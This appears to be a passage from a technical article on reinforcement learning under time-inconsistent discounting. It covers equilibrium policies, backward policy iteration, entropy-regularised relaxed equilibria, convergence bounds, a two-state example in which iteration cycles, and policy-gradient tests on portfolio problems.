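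Policy improvement starts with any policy and switches to a better action wherever there is one. In an ordinary MDP, a theorem guarantees that this never lowers the value of any state. Here, if the second self switches from waiting to taking the 3, its value rises from 6 to 9, but the first self's value of going on falls from 9 to 5. Lesmana and Pun (2021), in *A Subgame Perfect Equilibrium Reinforcement Learning Approach to Time-inconsistent Problems*, credit Matthew Sobel with a 1982 counterexample to the theorem for agents that dislike variance.

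### What the algorithm must store

The first self needs the last column of the table, which shows how it values what the second self will do. Bayraktar, Huang and colleagues call this an auxiliary value in *Relaxed Equilibria for Time-Inconsistent Markov Decision Processes* (2023). If an agent with sliding discounting uses the weights 1, 0.833, 0.714 and so on, tomorrow's self will apply those weights to its rewards, but today's self calculates the auxiliary value of tomorrow's state with 0.833, 0.714, 0.625 and so on. Each self chooses the action that maximizes the sum of immediate reward and expected auxiliary value.

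The auxiliary value has no simple Bellman equation, because calculating it from the following state requires a list that starts at 0.714, and the next step requires another list. In *Here, there and everywhere*, Possamaï and Rodriguez Polo (2026) describe the same difficulty for agents whose objective depends on a reference point that moves with them, such as their present wealth. Such an agent must keep track of a separate value for each reference point. Discounting by distance is the special case in which the reference point is the current time.

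A many-horizon agent can supply the auxiliary values if the discount function is an average of geometric ones and all the agent's heads learn the value of the policy the agent actually follows.

### Backward policy iteration

Lesmana and Pun built a general learning method for problems with a fixed last date. Its central equation adds a correction to the Bellman equation:

value today = today's reward + tomorrow's self's value − (tomorrow's self's valuation of the later rewards − today's self's valuation of them)

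In the example, going on is worth 2 + 9 − (9 − 3) = 5. The method stores what it needs for the correction in adjustment functions, which record how each self would value the rewards at each later date. The algorithm, backward policy iteration, then works as follows:

1. Start with any policy.
2. At the last date, calculate the value of every action in every state for the self that decides there, and choose the best action.
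3. Move back one date. Use the adjustment functions to calculate how that date's self values each action, given the new choices at all later dates, and choose the best action again.
4. After reaching the first date, return to the last one. Stop when a complete pass changes nothing.

If the values are exact and every step picks the best action, the first pass is backward induction and the second pass gives the same result. More passes matter when the program has to estimate the values from experience.

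Lesmana and Pun say that a new policy improves on an old one if each self prefers its new action to its old one, given that later selves also follow the new policy. The usual definition instead requires a higher value for every state. Lesmana and Pun prove that backward policy iteration improves the policy in their sense, terminates, and ends with an equilibrium policy.

The adjustment functions can take up a lot of memory. With 10 dates, 100 states and 5 actions, an ordinary table of action values has 5,000 entries. Recording how a self at each date and in each state would value every later reward takes about 11 million. If the selves' valuations differ only by date, as they do with discounting, about 110,000 entries are enough.

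Lesmana and Pun derived two learning programs from the method. One resembles Q-learning, and the other uses a separate network to choose actions. They tested both on a portfolio problem in which an investor wants high expected final wealth but low variance. This investor is inconsistent even without discounting. At the start, the investor may plan to take less risk after a gain, because this narrows the spread of possible final outcomes. Once the gain has happened, outcomes without it are no longer possible, so this reason disappears. The test therefore supports the general method but does not show how well the programs learn when discounting causes the inconsistency.

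### Learning with quasi-hyperbolic discounting

Quasi-hyperbolic discounting needs only one extra value. Let W(s) be the long-run value of state s under the policy that the agent follows, leaving out beta:

W(s) = reward + delta × expected W(next state)

Each self then chooses the action that maximises

reward + beta × delta × expected W(next state)

Since delta is constant, a program can learn W by ordinary temporal-difference learning. But it must learn W for the actions that its selves choose, not the ones that would make W highest.

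In 2024, S. R. Eshwar and colleagues proposed a learning algorithm for this case that needs no model of the environment. They proved that if the algorithm converges, it has found an equilibrium, but they did not prove that it always converges. They tested it on a standard inventory problem with random demand.

The simple structure of quasi-hyperbolic discounting also makes it easier to prove theoretical results. Bayraktar and colleagues report a result by Anna Jaśkiewicz and Andrzej Nowak that a quasi-hyperbolic agent has an equilibrium policy that randomizes among at most two actions in any state. The proof rewrites the problem in terms of an ordinary one with geometric discounting, so it does not extend easily to other discount functions.

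### Why a policy may have to randomise

Suppose the agent with the dripping tap needs a policy that treats the tap the same way every day. Neither always repairing it nor never repairing it is an equilibrium. If later selves always repair it, waiting costs 8.8 and repairing it now costs 10, so today's self waits. If later selves never repair it, the cost of waiting grows without limit, so today's self repairs it.

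A relaxed policy, which may choose actions at random with given probabilities, solves the problem. If every self repairs the tap with probability 0.4, a self that waits can expect 2.5 days of dripping before the repair. With a beta of 0.8, a repair cost of 10 and a dripping cost of 1 per day, waiting costs 0.8 × (10 + 2.5) = 10, the same as repairing now. Every self is indifferent, so none gains by changing its action.

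This example is consistent with Lattimore and Hutter's existence proof, because their policies can depend on the whole history. Repairing the tap on every third day, if it still drips, is an equilibrium without randomisation. But an ordinary reinforcement-learning policy depends only on the state, so it cannot follow this schedule unless the state includes the date.

Bayraktar and colleagues give a continuous-time example with two states. The agent chooses a rate from 0 to 1 at which to leave its current state, and its discount function is the average of e^(−t) and e^(−2t). It always wants to leave state 2 as fast as possible, but leaving state 1 at the full rate lowers its payoff by 0.875 per unit of time. If later selves always stay in state 1, the benefit of being in state 2 instead of state 1 is 0.880, so the present self should leave. If later selves always leave at the full rate, the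 benefit is only 0.871, so the present self should stay.

A steady intermediate rate doesn't help, because its cost is too high for the speed it gives. An equilibrium must therefore mix the two extremes. By the same formulas, choosing the full rate with probability about 0.36 brings the benefit to exactly 0.875.

The agent needs to randomise because it is time-inconsistent. If it used only the first of the two discount rates, it should leave state 1 whatever its later selves do, and if it used only the second, it should stay. Bayraktar and colleagues show that a time-consistent agent can always get the best possible value without randomising.

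### A bonus that smooths the choice

Even if a relaxed equilibrium exists, it is hard to compute. When two actions have equal value, the agent is willing to mix them in any proportion, but a tiny change in their values makes it choose one with certainty. Bayraktar and colleagues avoid this jump by adding a bonus for randomness to the agent's rewards. The bonus is λ times the policy's entropy, which measures how evenly the policy spreads probability across actions. For two actions, entropy is 0 if the choice is certain and 0.69 if both are equally likely.

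With the bonus, each self has exactly one best response to its later selves. It gives each action a probability proportional to

e^(value of the action/λ)

where the value is the immediate reward plus the expected auxiliary value. A small change in the values now causes only a small change in the policy. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem then guarantees that some policy is the best response to itself, which makes it an equilibrium of the problem with the bonus.

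Reducing λ towards zero gives a sequence of such equilibria. Bayraktar and colleagues prove that at least part of this sequence approaches a relaxed equilibrium of the original problem. In the dripping tap example, the daily probability of repair changes as follows.

| Weight of the bonus, λ | Probability of repairing |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.29 |
| 0.1 | 0.38 |
| 0.01 | 0.398 |
| no bonus | 0.4 |

Their proof covers finitely many states and any discount function whose weights have a finite sum, so it excludes ordinary hyperbolic discounting. Cao and Wang extend it to infinitely many states and unbounded rewards. In *Equilibrium under Time-Inconsistency*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026) prove a similar result in continuous time, which supports using a small bonus in learning programs. They assume that the agent controls only the state's average direction of movement, not how much it fluctuates.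 Many investment problems violate this assumption, because buying more shares also makes wealth more volatile.

### How fast policy iteration converges

The bonus suggests a simple algorithm that starts with a guess at the auxiliary values, calculates the policy that is the best response to them, computes the auxiliary values that would result if every self followed that policy, and repeats. Bayraktar and colleagues left open whether this converges. Huang, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Policy Iteration Achieves Regularized Equilibrium under Time Inconsistency*, proved that it does for a class of continuous-time problems with a fixed end date.

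In August 2026, Cao and Wang studied the same algorithm for problems without an end date. They assume that the discount function is an average of geometric ones, with discount factors no higher than some number ρ. The error in the auxiliary values then shrinks in every round to at most θ times its previous size, where

θ = ρ × C₁/(λ × (1 − ρ × C₀))

The constants C₀ and C₁ depend on the problem. The result requires both ρ × C₀ and θ to be below 1, so it applies when the agent discounts strongly enough for the chosen bonus. Under these conditions, the problem has only one equilibrium when the bonus is included.

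Cao and Wang also bound how far the learned policy is from an equilibrium of the original problem, without the bonus. Let ε be the most that any self could gain by changing its present action while later selves keep to the policy. After n rounds,

ε ≤ C × (λ × (1 + |ln λ|) + θⁿ⁻¹ × initial error)

where C is another constant. With infinitely many states, the permitted gain may be larger in some states than in others. The first term is the price of the bonus, which makes the agent randomise more than it should. The second is the error left because the program has run for only n rounds.

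Lowering λ reduces the first term but makes the second shrink more slowly. Suppose θ is 0.05/λ. With λ = 0.1, the first term is 0.33 and the second halves in every round. With λ = 0.06, the first term falls to 0.23, but the second shrinks by only a sixth per round. At λ = 0.05, θ reaches 1 and the guarantee no longer holds. The bound therefore stays above about 0.20 × C, however many rounds the program runs. Cao and Wang describe the bound as the first explicit guarantee of this kind for policy iteration in time-inconsistent control.

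One example of convergence uses a problem with six states and a discount function that averages powers of 0.85 and 0.10. The change from one round to the next shrank roughly exponentially. The test used λ = 2.5, but the error bound only covers values up to 1. The test therefore shows that the algorithm can converge, but not that the resulting policy is close to an equilibrium without the bonus.

### A two-state problem that never settles

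Cao and Wang's other example shows what can happen when discounting is weak. State 1 is a safe place that the agent never leaves and where nothing happens. In state 2, the agent chooses a number a between 0 and 1, which is its probability of moving to state 1, and pays 2 + 4a. It can thus pay 2 at every step to stay or 6 once to escape. The weight of a reward k steps away is

(0.99ᵏ + 0.01ᵏ)/2

and λ is 0.01. With a discount factor of 0.99 alone, the agent would escape at once. With 0.01 alone, it would stay.

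Let x be the present self's value of being in state 2 tomorrow. Escaping gives up 4 relative to staying but avoids x, so the agent should escape if x is below −4 and stay if it is above. The table shows the algorithm's steps from a starting guess of x = 0, using Cao and Wang's formulas.

| Round | x before the round | Average probability of escaping | x after the round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.0025 | −81.7 |
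| 2 | −81.7 | 0.9999 | −3.04 |
| 3 | −3.04 | 0.0104 | −50.6 |
| 4 | −50.6 | 0.9998 | −3.04 |
| 5 | −3.04 | 0.0104 | −50.7 |

If later selves will escape, being in state 2 tomorrow is not very bad, so today's self stays. But if every self reasons this way, the agent remains in state 2 for a long time and x falls to about −51. In the next round every self wants to escape, which brings x back to −3.04. Cao and Wang prove that the algorithm converges to this cycle.

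The problem has exactly one equilibrium with the bonus, at x ≈ −3.998, where the agent escapes with an average probability of about 0.49. Policy iteration cannot reach it even from a nearby starting point, because each round overshoots by more than the previous error. A unique equilibrium therefore does not guarantee that policy iteration will converge to it.

The cycle arises because the algorithm changes every self's policy at once, while each self's best response assumes that the others will keep their old policies. Smaller steps prevent the cycle in this example. If each round moves x only 5 per cent of the way to its new value, x goes from 0 to the equilibrium under the same formulas. With steps above about 6 per cent, x does not settle there, and a programmer would not normally know this limit in advance.

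### Policy gradients and portfolio tests

Guo, Huang and Yu (2026), in *Deterministic Policy Gradient for Learning Equilibrium in Time-Inconsistent Control Problems*, avoid the bonus altogether. Their program learns a policy that always takes the same action in the same state at the same time. It learns from experience, without being given a model of the environment, and alternates between two stages:

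- It holds the auxiliary values fixed and adds a correction based on them to the reward. This gives an ordinary time-consistent problem, so the program can improve its policy by adjusting each action in the direction that increases value.
- It holds the policy fixed and updates the auxiliary values until they match the outcomes that this policy produces.

Guo and colleagues prove that the repeated updates in the second stage converge under certain assumptions, but this does not guarantee that alternating between the stages converges. In Cao and Wang's example, calculating the auxiliary values exactly in every round did not prevent the cycle. Guo and colleagues' program also smooths its updates by averaging successive estimates, which may help for the same reason that small steps help in Cao and Wang's example.

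They tested the program on two financial problems. In the first, an investor weighs the expected value of final wealth against its variance. The program's formulas had the same mathematical form as the known solution, so it only had to learn their parameters. After 10,000 episodes, the learned policy and values were close to the true ones. The program also learned faster, more accurately and more stably than a method that used randomised policies and an entropy bonus.

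The second problem, in which an investor with non-exponential discounting tries to track a target, is the more relevant test for inconsistent discounting. The program used neural networks whose structure came from a partly known solution, and it again closely matched the theoretical results. But the learned policies varied more between runs than in a version with exponential discounting, which suggests that equilibrium policies are harder to learn reliably even when the designers roughly know the solution.

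Both problems have an equilibrium without randomisation. In the tap problem, a program that always acts the same way when the tap is dripping could not represent the equilibrium. The entropy methods can, but their bonus must be large enough for the iteration to settle and small enough not to distort the result.

The methods that look for an equilibrium have been shown to work on portfolios, an inventory and a six-state problem. These tests are all much smaller than the Atari experiments of Fedus and colleagues, whose agent did not look for an equilibrium. A larger task would usually have no known solution for comparison, but researchers could estimate ε directly by changing one action at a time, letting the learned policy continue from there, and measuring whether the self that made the change is better off by its own weights.
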